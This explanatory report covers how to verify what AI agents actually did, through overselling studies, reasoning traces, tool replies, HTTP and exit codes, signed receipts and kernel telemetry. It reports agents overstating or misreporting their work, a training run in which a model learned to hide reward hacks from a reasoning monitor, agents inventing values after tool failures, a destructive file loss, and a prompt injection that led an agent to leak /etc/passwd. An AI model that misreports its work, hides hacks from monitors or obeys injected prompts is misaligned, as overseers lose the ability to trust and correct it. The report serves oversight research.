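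The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Confirming whether the data still existed required checking Replit's systems, even though a confession like this can seem trustworthy because it is against the agent's interest. Reports can be wrong about failure as well as success, and a user who believed this one might have abandoned recoverable data.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

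Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff's use of coding agents. It used a model to identify "overselling", where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better verified than the transcript supported. Overselling appeared in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own, with severe cases in 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Severe overselling had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production, and Transluce used a second model to challenge each severe verdict.

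| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions missing from the report | Actions per session, average of 5,115 sessions | 90.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions not answered correctly from reports | 4,799 questions | 48.0% |
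| Transluce | Any overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | 3,627 of its own sessions | 5.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The highest figure mostly measures how much the reports condense the sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same public dataset as Transluce, and a report in it could omit nine-tenths of the actions without being misleading. Smyth and colleagues' headline rate covers only reviews that were already incomplete, and it falls to 54.6% when complete reviews are included. Their tasks also required long, tedious reading, whereas a real session might involve only a small edit and one test run. Transluce's figure varies by a factor of 19 within a single set of sessions, depending on the severity threshold.

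Some differences, however, would make Transluce count more cases than OverclaimBench. Transluce judged each session at its worst moment, so a false claim counted even if the agent later corrected it, while OverclaimBench judged only the final message and any saved report. Transluce also counted quite mild cases, such as an agent that listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not have seen it. But Transluce may have missed some omissions, which it found harder to detect than false statements because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something that never happened.

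The sixfold difference between the two sets of Transluce sessions is harder to explain, because the rubric and judge were the same. The tasks, models and users all differed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that overselling is more common, and more visible, when people give agents difficult work that is hard to check. That may explain part of the difference, but Transluce did not run the same tasks in both settings, and it warns against using its figures to compare models.

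All of these rates come from comparing reports with transcripts. An operator can't convert them into a rate of failed refunds or missing files, because a report of success can match its transcript perfectly even when the action failed.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can contain facts missing from the agent's report. In the session with the converted tests, the agent mentioned the deleted test in its reasoning but not in its summary. Reasoning is probably the best written evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but it can be wrong about what happened. In the session with the broken question tool, choices the user never made first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

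Operators often have little of an agent's reasoning to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning entries in only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions. The median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the developers' tools had saved summaries rather than the full text.

Training can also change how much the reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of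 hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted suspicious phrases in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Google cites the result to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

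Some models can also control their reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. Reasoning that describes taking a shortcut is still worth investigating, because a model is unlikely to describe a shortcut it did not consider. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence that the agent took none, especially if training penalized such mentions.

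## Tool return values and API acknowledgements

An agent's report can contain no more information about what happened than the tool results it is based on. Most results are sets of named fields, and fields in the same result can come from different sources. One field may be a copy of an argument the agent sent, while another holds a total that the service has just read from its ledger. An agent or dashboard that reduces the whole result to "success" discards this distinction.

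### The fields of a refund reply

Suppose the agent sends `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40)` to an imaginary payment service that queues its refunds, and gets back this reply.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from | What it can show about the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order` | 1182 | The agent's argument | Nothing |
| `amount` | 40 | The agent's argument | Nothing |
| `ok` | true | A line in the service's code | That the code reached that line |
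| `status` | "submitted" | The queue | That the request is waiting |
| `refund_id` | "rf_90317" | A new record at the service | That the record exists |
| `attempts` | 1 | A counter of tries | How often the service has tried |
| `refunded_total` | 0 | A read of the ledger | That no money has moved yet |

The arguments copied into a refund tool's return value show what the service received, so comparing them with the plan can reveal a mistyped amount. They would be the same even if the refund failed.

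A refund tool might return `ok` after posting the refund to the ledger, or after only checking that the order number exists. The reply looks the same in both cases, so an auditor has to read the code or the documentation to find out what `ok` measures.

Real payment services make similar distinctions. Adyen answers a refund request with a message such as `refund-received` and a unique reference. It sends the final status later by webhook, an automatic message to the merchant's server. According to Adyen, a `success` value of `true` in the webhook means that its own checks passed and that it sent the refund to the card scheme. The refund usually goes through after that, but in rare cases the scheme rejects or reverses it. In its payment records, Adyen uses a separate status, `Refunded`, when the funds have returned to the customer's bank.

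An identifier such as `refund_id` shows that the service created a record, possibly long before it moves any money. It mainly lets the agent look up the refund later. Because it is hard to guess, it is also some evidence that the call took place. A reference that the caller chose and the service copied back is less useful for both purposes, since it may not correspond to any record.

Counts are easy to misread when a tool handles many items at once. A tool that issues 50 refunds and returns `processed: 50` may be counting passes through a loop. If each refund has an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one fails in 92% of such batches, but the loop count is still 50 every time. A count of new ledger entries would be lower than 50 by the number of failed refunds.

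The last field, `refunded_total`, is a measurement only if the service reads the ledger after handling the request. The service could instead add the requested amount to the old total and return the sum, which would match the ledger whenever the refund worked. An agent can avoid relying on how the service computes the field by reading the ledger separately.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured how often agents made up a value, or an excuse for not giving one, after a tool failed. They did so in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. By far the most important factor was whether the tool's reply explicitly signaled the failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate by about a factor of ten.

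### Exit codes when nobody answers the prompt

A command can return exit code 0 because it prompted the user and got no answer. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight harnesses and 158 command-line invocations that normally prompt the user, for example to confirm a deletion. Seven of the harnesses close a program's input when no terminal is attached. With its input closed, a program that asks whether to delete some files reads an end-of-file marker instead of an answer and uses its default.

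With closed input, 18 of 156 invocations (11.5%) returned 0 without performing the requested action. For example, `rm -i` left the files in place, and `docker system prune`, which clears unused data, removed nothing. In another 12 invocations, the program went ahead without the usual confirmation, as when `ssh-keygen` wrote a security key with an empty passphrase. The default can also be destructive, as in one of the paper's examples, where a migration script dropped a database and returned 0, and the agent reported that the rows "are still present".

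Keeping the input open removes most of these false returns, but with it open at a terminal where nobody typed, 123 of 125 invocations hung until the researchers stopped them.

Pipes, which feed one command's output into the next, can also hide a failure. By default, the shell gives the whole chain the exit code of its last command, so `python export.py | tail -5` returns 0 as long as `tail` works, even if `export.py` fails. Yang and colleagues replayed commands that had stalled in public benchmark runs, this time with closed input, and 41 returned 0. Of those, 12 had not done their work, and 6 had printed a failure message that a pipe kept out of the exit code.

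A program called Receipt keeps the input open, reads from the operating system what each process is waiting for, and reports this to the agent. Five models made 34 false claims of success with closed input and 9 with Receipt. The models were the same in both conditions, so most of the original false claims came from what the harness let them observe.

### HTTP 200 and 202

Web services attach a three-digit status code to each reply. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines 200 (OK) to mean that the request succeeded. The meaning of success depends on the request. Services generally use the POST method for actions such as refunds, and a 200 reply to a POST contains the status or the results of the action. If a service defines the action as "submit a refund for review", 200 is correct as soon as the refund is in the review queue.

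In the HTTP standard, a 202 (Accepted) reply means that the server has accepted the request but has not finished processing it, and might never act on it. The standard calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal". HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work ends, so the reply should describe the current status and point to a status monitor, where the client can follow progress.

Parts of the HTTP standard tie the server's reply to what the server did. For a deletion, a server should return 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but has not happened yet. If the deletion has happened, it should return 200 with a description of the outcome, or 204 if it has nothing to add. After a PUT, which stores data at an address, a server may return an ETag (a label for a particular version of the data) only if it saved the data exactly as received. On a server that follows the standard,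 an ETag in that reply is therefore a measurement of the write.

Tools often discard the API's status code before the model reads the result. A refund tool might contain the line `if response.ok: return "Refund issued"`. In Requests, a popular Python library, `response.ok` is true for every code below 400, so the tool returns the same message for a 200 (OK) and a 202 (accepted but not yet completed). Neither the model nor a supervisor who reads only the transcript can tell from that message which code the API sent.

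A service can also return 200 after ignoring part of the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports four searches of a commercial directory of people, all of which returned 200 with no error.

| Seniority requested | Company size requested | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | None | 160,884 |

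The service did not recognize `vice_president`, so it found nobody. The size range needed a comma, and the service dropped the filter when it received a hyphen instead. The researchers could tell because the search returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as a search with no size limit. A careful agent might be suspicious of an empty result, but 160,884 people looks like a normal answer.

This method reverses the test for a measurement by holding the world nearly still and changing the request, which shows whether a reply depends on each argument at all. Across 27 vendors, the way the documentation stated the allowed values predicted whether a call would fail silently. When a machine-readable schema stated them, malformed calls by Li and colleagues returned an error in all 111 cases. When only the prose description stated them, 44 of 61 malformed calls failed silently. In full runs against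 such endpoints, agents noticed the silent failure 12% of the time, wrongly told the user that nothing existed 41% of the time, and invented a figure 12% of the time. In a separate test, the description gave only examples of the allowed values, and every model failed to find the right ones, in 88 of 88 attempts. After the researchers wrote the allowed values into the schema, the failures fell to 0 of 89.

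### Queued work and partial failure

With queued work, the acknowledgement always comes before the effect. Adyen might reply `refund-received` on Monday and find on Tuesday that the customer has closed the account. One of its sample messages gives "Closed account" as the reason for a failed refund. Adyen sends that message to the merchant's server. Unless somebody has arranged to pass it to the agent, the transcript will end with the acknowledgement, and any evaluation based on the transcript won't reflect the failure.

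Checking a status monitor helps, but its fields need as much scrutiny as the API's first reply. A job status of "completed" may mean only that the program processing the queue reached the end of its instructions.

One request can also have several effects, and some may fail while others succeed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes compound actions in which an internal error stops part of the work, but the service returns HTTP 200 with partial data or no error. The kettle refund might involve returning the money, updating the stock count and emailing the customer. If only the email is sent, a single `ok` field has no correct value, and it would be `true` if the programmer had the email step set it. A separate field for each effect would at least make partial failure visible.

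*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent failure" to mean any reply with a success status whose content does not answer the request. To catch a service that ignores a write, it lists checking that a later read returns what the agent wrote. In its survey of 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs, 61 operations allowed some kind of exact check.

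### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent said it could not rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss of his files to July 21. Gupta published his account four days later, and WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes his explanation.

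1. The agent ran `mkdir` to create the new folder one level up. The command failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
2. The agent ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move all the files into it. No folder had that name, so Windows treated it as a new filename. It gave the first file that name, then gave the second file the same name and overwrote the first, and so on until only the last file was left.
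3. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. The agent looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

The agent did not check for the folder between the first two commands, which Gupta's analysis identifies as the central mistake. Listing the parent folder's contents would have been enough to catch it. If the explanation is right, any count of files moved would also have been misleading, because after three such moves Windows would have renamed three files correctly and two of them would no longer exist.

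Gupta reconstructed this explanation afterwards. He wrote in his post that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works", had produced the analysis with the help of AI, and would like experts to correct it. Several people tried to in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage. One commenter, layer8, wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single filename and stops with an error. Another, llm_nerd, wrote that the same command creates the missing folder. They can't both be right about the same setup, but under either account the files would not have overwritten one another. A third commenter, clippyplz, pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, and that the recorded output shows no such file.

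The documentation does not settle the question either. Microsoft states that `move` asks before overwriting a file unless the command runs inside a batch script, and its page does not describe the renaming in Gupta's explanation. Layer8 suggested that the agent might run its commands through a batch script, which would remove the prompt. The agent's explanation was that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", but it had no more information about the cause than Gupta did.

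The agent still needed to check whether the folder existed, whatever `move` did next. The incident also shows a fault in the harness. The agent told Gupta that its security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder, yet it had just run a command that sent files there. An agent with these permissions can't check its own work with its ordinary file tools.

### Outcome Monitors and learned contracts

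The harness can also check tool results itself, without relying on the agent to notice a problem. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that learns what each tool's replies normally look like and warns the agent when a reply breaks the pattern. They tested it mainly on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in which some tools return corrupted data in the usual format.

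The program learns from recorded runs in which nothing went wrong, none of them from the task it will be tested on. For every tool, it records which fields always appear and what types of value they hold. It then looks for regularities, which the paper calls contracts, and keeps only those that hold in every example.

| Contract | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| A result field equals the argument of the same name | 2 calls |
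| A number is always above zero | 3 values |
| A category, such as a currency, comes from a fixed set | 4 values, with no more than 8 distinct ones |
| Two numbers lie on one straight line | 4 pairs, with at least 3 distinct values |
| One date never falls after another | 2 pairs |

The program built sets of contracts containing 15,041 rules from 400 clean workflows in under two seconds, without calling a language model. When a reply breaks a rule, the program passes the reply on unchanged and adds a notice, which the agent can ignore. The notice names the broken rule, such as a ban on negative prices or a requirement that the flight number match the one requested, and lists other tools that could do the same step.

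On the benchmark's harder tasks, the contracts flagged 79.6% of the hidden faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of normal results. These rates are per tool result, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a long run. If 1 result in 100 were faulty, only about 37% of the alarms would be real. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 114 fault-free runs. Agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, but five tasks succeeded only with it and five others only without it.

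When the researchers put a hidden fault into every task, the monitor raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9% (35 of 320) to 28.1% (90 of 320). Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list of alternative tools. In a follow-up experiment that attached a warning to every result, warnings without the list left the completion rate at about its original level, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 percentage points.

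The monitor did much worse on faults that its contracts were not designed to express. An author who had not seen the contracts wrote eight types of fault based on real incidents, and the monitor caught about 46% of these faults. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible-looking text. It detected a substituted reference number in only 1 of 9 cases. This is worrying for payments, because a wrong reference could attach a refund to somebody else's order. The notices had no measurable effect on completion in this experiment, partly because agents finished about two-thirds of the tasks despite the faults.

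Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the monitor on recorded replies from 427 public tools, without adding any faults, and it flagged 0.80% of the replies. One flagged reply had arrived as a transport success but contained only an error message about an invalid flight identifier. Of the 590 broken rules, 6 involved copied fields that did not match their arguments. The researchers did not check every flag, and many were probably harmless changes in format.

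Contracts of this kind can detect a failure only if it changes the reply. In AGIBenchmark's paired tasks, the reply was the same whether or not the operation had taken effect, so no rule about the reply could have distinguished success from failure.

### Using the copied-field rule to find echoes

Panthi and Abdelfattah use the copied-field rule to check consistency. If the agent asks about one flight and the reply names another, something has gone wrong. The rule might also help an auditor list the fields that only repeat the request and so give no evidence of what happened. This second use is an inference from their method, and their experiments did not test it.

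Let aᵢ[f] be the value of argument f in call i, and yᵢ[f] the value of the result field with the same name. The rule accepts f if

aᵢ[f] = yᵢ[f] for every observed call i, with at least two calls

If this equality holds under all conditions, the request completely determines the field's value. Given the request, the field then provides no information about whether the refund happened, so it is an echo. But the recorded calls may not cover all conditions. Suppose the imaginary payment service stops queueing and tries to post each refund before it replies. An auditor collects replies to two successful refunds and then to one that a colleague has deliberately blocked.

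| Field | Order 1182, $40 | Order 1190, $15 | Order 1204, $72 (blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order` | 1182 | 1190 | 1204 |
| `amount` | 40 | 15 | 72 |
| `ok` | true | true | true |
| `refund_id` | "rf_90317" | "rf_90322" | "rf_90340" |
| `refunded_total` | 40 | 15 | 0 |

The rule correctly lists `order` and `amount` from the two successful refunds. It skips `refunded_total` because it compares only fields with the same name. An auditor who relaxed the rule to catch renamed copies would wrongly list `refunded_total` too, because it equals the requested amount whenever a refund succeeds. `amount` and `refunded_total` differ only in the blocked refund, where `amount` is still 72 but `refunded_total` is 0.

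This matters because the contracts come from successful runs, in which an echo and a measurement agree. Including ordinary failures would help only with enough examples. If 5% of refunds fail, a measurement has a 90% chance of matching the argument in both calls the rule requires. It would take 59 calls to bring that chance below 5%.

The rule also misses echoes that are not exact copies. The `ok` field is true in all three replies, including the one for the blocked refund, but the request has no `ok` argument to compare it with. An auditor would need a second rule that lists fields whose value never changes. The copied-field rule would also miss an amount that a service converts from $40 to 4,000 cents, even though the figure still comes entirely from the request.

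## Execution traces, signed receipts and system telemetry

Software other than the model, such as the harness, the operating system or a payment service, also records an agent's work. An agent usually has less power to alter records kept by systems further from it, but even those records can merely repeat what the agent requested. For example, an agent can't alter a payment service's log of incoming refund requests, but that log would be the same even if no money had moved.

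### Harness traces

A trace consists of timed records called spans, each covering one operation, such as a tool call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for these records, has a draft format for tool calls in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Most of the format's fields describe the request.

| Field | Where the value comes from | When the harness records it |
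|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The request | Recommended |
| Call identifier | The request | If available |
| Tool type and description | The tool's definition | If available |
| Arguments | The request | Only if the operator opts in |
| Result | The execution | Only if the operator opts in |
| Error type | The execution | If the call ended in an error |

With the default settings, the span for a refund call that ends without an error contains little more than the tool's name, an identifier and the start and end times that every span has. It would have the same fields if the bank blocked the refund but the service still replied `ok: true`. Spans leave out arguments and results by default partly because these can contain sensitive information.

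A recorded result is only as informative as the tool's reply. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines it as the tool call's result "if any and if execution was successful", but a harness may count a call as successful whenever the tool's code returns without raising an exception. A call would therefore count as successful even if the tool turned an HTTP 202, which means only that the request was accepted for processing, into "Refund issued". A missing result may mean that the operator didn't opt in to recording results, the tool returned nothing, or the call failed.

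A trace is much better evidence of whether the harness ran the call. It can show that an agent planned a refund but never requested it, or reported that tests passed without running any.

### Receipts signed by the runtime

An agent can write a fake tool call into its own messages, as METR found in some transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes signed receipts that a model cannot forge. The runtime, the part of the harness that executes tools, makes a receipt for every call.

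1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime runs it.
2. The runtime computes a SHA-256 hash of the input and another of the raw output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes.
3. The runtime extracts a count of the results and some key facts from the output, such as the sender of an email.
4. The runtime combines the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, and uses a secret key to compute a signature from them.
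5. The runtime stores the receipt and gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
6. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim with its source. A checking program then verifies the signature on any receipt the model cites and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

Basu tested the method on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained an inserted falsehood, with 200 scenarios for each of six types, and the other 600 contained none.

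| Inserted falsehood | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact from the output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The checker wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six error types average about 87%, and the two figures should match because there were equal numbers of each type. The checker also missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is surprising because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Basu acknowledges that real models may make subtler errors than the inserted ones.

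Basu states that changing the count of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed signature formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts. If a developer followed the formula exactly, somebody with access to the stored receipts could change either one unnoticed, unless the checker recomputed them from the original output. The same secret key is used to both create and verify signatures, so an operator who holds it can forge receipts even though the model cannot.

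A valid receipt shows that the runtime made the call and received a particular output, but not that the output was correct. If a payment service returns `ok: true` for a refund that never went through, the runtime will sign a hash of that reply, and the agent's claim that the service reported success will pass the check. In Basu's benchmark, 98.7% of the claims in the highest trust category were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from tools that had returned wrong data. That percentage depends on the tools. If a refund tool always replied "success" but failed 5% of the time, about 5% of verified claims that a refund went through would be false.

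A genuine receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using hashes to link the exact words of the claim, the source passage that supports it, the version of that source, and the sequence of actions that led to the answer. The researchers made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving evidence from one claim to another, and the verifier detected 1,275. For evidence moved between claims, storing a citation and a separate trace caught only 18% of the substitutions, and giving the two a shared run number raised this to 23%.

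Hu and colleagues check a receipt's integrity separately from whether its evidence supports the claim. In one test, the verifier rejected all 144 receipts with altered hashes, quotes, event orders or similar damage. It accepted all 16 intact receipts whose claims had been written to pass a simple word-matching rule, because the integrity check does not assess meaning. An agent could therefore attach the claim "the refund went through" to a genuine reply of "submitted", and the receipt would be valid. In another test with 384 pairs of claims and sources, word matching accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, and a stricter rule that looked for conflicts accepted 7%. The method assumes that the harness and its logger record events accurately.

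### System calls and eBPF

Harness traces and runtime receipts cover only the calls that pass through the harness. When an agent runs a shell script, the harness may record one call while the script starts dozens of other programs. Each program must use system calls, which are requests to the operating system's core, or kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to these calls without changing the agent's code. The kernel checks each monitoring program for unsafe operations before loading it.

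Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to collect two streams of data. The intent stream contains the agent's exchanges with its language model. AgentSight reads these in the encryption library, before the computer encrypts outgoing text and after it decrypts incoming text. The action stream contains kernel events, such as starting programs, opening files and making network connections. AgentSight matches the streams using three clues:

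- **Process lineage:** the agent's program, or one of its descendants, performed the action.
- **Timing:** the action followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

For example, if a response contains `python export.py` and a child process of the agent's program starts Python with that filename 200 milliseconds later, the filename, the parent process and the timing all link the two events. A second language model then checks the matched record for suspicious behavior.

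In one case study, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model judged that the actions did not fit the task. The other two case studies involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that blocked one another's access to files. These three successes show that the method can work, but not how often it detects problems or raises false alarms.

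AgentSight slowed one coding agent by an average of 2.9% across three tasks. The slowdown was 3.4% for reading a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. Each task ran three times with AgentSight and three times without, all on one server. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds, so its slowdown was only 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs.

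### What a system call shows

For a file on the agent's own machine, a system call's return value usually measures what happened. If a full disk stops a script from writing `orders.csv`, the write call returns an error even if the script exits with code 0. A monitor that records only the start of each system call would miss the error, because the call looks the same at that point whether or not it succeeds.

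Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, therefore record file operations when the kernel returns a result. Their monitor counts a read or write only if the kernel transferred at least one byte, and a rename only if the kernel reported success. In the Gemini CLI incident, a similar record on Windows would probably have shown whether `mkdir` failed and what `move` did to each file.

Even a successful write call doesn't prove that the correct data is on the disk. The kernel may write fewer bytes than the program requested, and it often holds new data in memory before putting it on the disk. The returned byte count also doesn't show whether the contents are right, and another program may delete the file afterward.

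System calls are weak evidence of effects on a remote service. For the kettle refund, the kernel's record shows that the agent's machine connected to the payment service and sent some data. The record would look much the same if the service rejected the refund. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, notes that kernel monitoring with eBPF exposes calls such as `connect()` and `write()` but not meanings such as "send email" or "query database". It rates kernel-level control as the hardest kind to bypass, but does not let vendors claim compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

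Decrypting the traffic would reveal its content but add little evidence of the effect. A monitor could read the payment service's reply the way AgentSight reads the model's responses, which would give it an accurate copy of the acknowledgement the agent received.

### Following an action beyond the agent's processes

AgentSight can lose track of an action that continues after the agent stops. An agent might write a script and use cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times, to run it an hour later. Cron is not a descendant of the agent's program, and an hour is far longer than 500 milliseconds, so neither lineage nor timing links the script to the agent.

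*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels files and network connections as well as processes. The label is a number that AgentLoupe assigns to each exchange when the agent sends its model a new prompt. Any program the agent starts inherits the number. A file gets the number when a labeled program writes to it, and passes it to any program that opens it. If the agent writes a script and cron runs it later, the number still links that run to the original exchange.

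Bao and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, an agent scheduled a script that later opened a remote-control connection, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange that produced the script. In the second, an agent in one session planted a harmful instruction in a file that a later session read and followed. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels spread to unrelated programs or fail to reach related ones.

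They also measured AgentSight's overhead on three tasks like those in the original study, with five runs of each.

| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two AgentSight averages agree, so an overhead of a few percent seems credible. The figures for individual tasks differ considerably, and the differences between tasks may be mostly noise.

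Agent-Warden uses similar labels for files and processes but does not record the model's exchanges. Cui and colleagues had an agent's script write and rename a file that an unrelated program later read. An application trace from the monitoring platform Langfuse did not connect the two programs, because nobody had instrumented the second one. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the connection in all 30 of its runs on each of two processor types, and added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time. Agent-Warden deliberately errs toward too many links. For instance, when a child program ends, it marks the parent as affected even if the parent never used the child's output.

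These labels show which request led to an action, but someone still has to check whether the action had the intended result. If cron runs an export script with the wrong date in it, AgentLoupe can trace the resulting file to the right prompt, but the file will contain the wrong day's orders.

### Records from the service at the other end

The payment service is better placed than the agent's machine to record whether a refund happened. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then submits it to a public log that makes later changes detectable. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the receipt without the service's key. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processing time.

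The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied". It provides independent evidence that the service received the call. Under the protocol, the service performs the action before it writes the receipt. But a service that queues refunds might treat adding one to the queue as the action, in which case a "success" receipt, like an HTTP 200, would not show that the refund was paid. Figuera reports that no services had adopted the protocol.

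*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) focuses on changes of state instead of calls. Its system is for agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, so using it to monitor what agents do extends the original work. In the main type of record, a component reports that something has changed state, such as a web service going from "ready" to "degraded". The record can include a reference to the task that caused the change. A payment service could use such a record to report that refund `rf_90317` went from "pending" to "settled".

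This record would measure the refund if the software created it from the completed ledger entry. But a programmer could instead place the line that creates the record just before the ledger update. If the update then failed, the service would have signed a false record. He and Yu's guarantees assume that the software producing the records is trustworthy, and the signatures protect a record only after it exists.

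For a 2026 paper, He and Yu caused 120 faults in two test systems and asked language models to find the causes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved an F1 of 0.867 with ordinary structured logs, 0.902 with state-change records, and 0.953 with those records and a map of how the services depended on one another, so some of the gain came from the map. The models were old by the time the paper came out, so newer ones may gain less. The record-keeping system also detected all 500 changes the researchers made to stored records, but they did not test it with a component that reported a change that never happened.

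### Is the action log or the resulting state the truth?

One view is that a secure log of an agent's actions is the true account of what happened. Figuera, for example, presents receipts as a way for owners to learn what an agent did, rather than what it claims it did. The opposing view is that only the resulting state matters, since a customer who is owed $40 does not benefit from a perfect record of the attempt to pay it.

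Checking the resulting state can miss serious problems. In AgentSight's test, the agent sent the list of user accounts to an outside server. The system calls revealed the leak, but comparing the machine before and after would not have, because the file did not change. The state may also fail to show who caused a change. A $40 refund in the ledger could have come from the agent or from a human colleague who handled the same complaint.

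An action log has the opposite weakness. Working out the state from it means assuming that every action had its usual effect and nothing changed the result afterwards. Both assumptions can fail for a refund, because a bank can reject it or a card scheme can reverse it days later.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "log" for both records of attempts, such as a harness trace, and records of effects, such as a bank ledger, whose entries add up to the current balance. To find out whether the customer was paid, an operator should trust a record of effects, or a direct check of the account, over any record of attempts. The operator still needs the record of attempts to find out whether the agent skipped an identity check or leaked a file.

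### What an empty log means

An empty log may mean that nothing happened or that nobody was recording. Let p be the probability that an event occurred, and let c, the coverage, be the probability that the log would contain the event if it had occurred. If the log never contains false entries, then

P(event | empty log) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent issued an unauthorized refund. If the log would capture 99% of such refunds, an empty log cuts the probability to about 0.05%. If it would capture only 50%, the probability falls to 2.6%. If logging was off, the probability stays at 5%.

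Each of the records in this section has known gaps that can leave it empty.

| Record | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | Tool calls that no developer has instrumented |
| AgentSight | Actions by programs that do not descend from the agent's |
| Agent-Warden | Network activity and some less common ways of accessing files |
| Figuera's receipts | Calls to services that do not issue receipts |
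| He and Yu's records | Changes made by code that produces no record |

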